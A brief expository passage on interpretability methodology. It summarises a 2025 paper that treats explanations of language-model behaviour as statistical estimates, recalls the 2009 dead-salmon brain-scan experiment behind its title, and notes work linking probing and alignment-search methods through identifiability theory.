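Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with some uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives, such as the accounts in which the verb's number comes from "boy" or from "holds". The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for making many comparisons. Joshi and colleagues add that identifiability theory could show when different methods, such as probes and alignment search, should give equivalent results.
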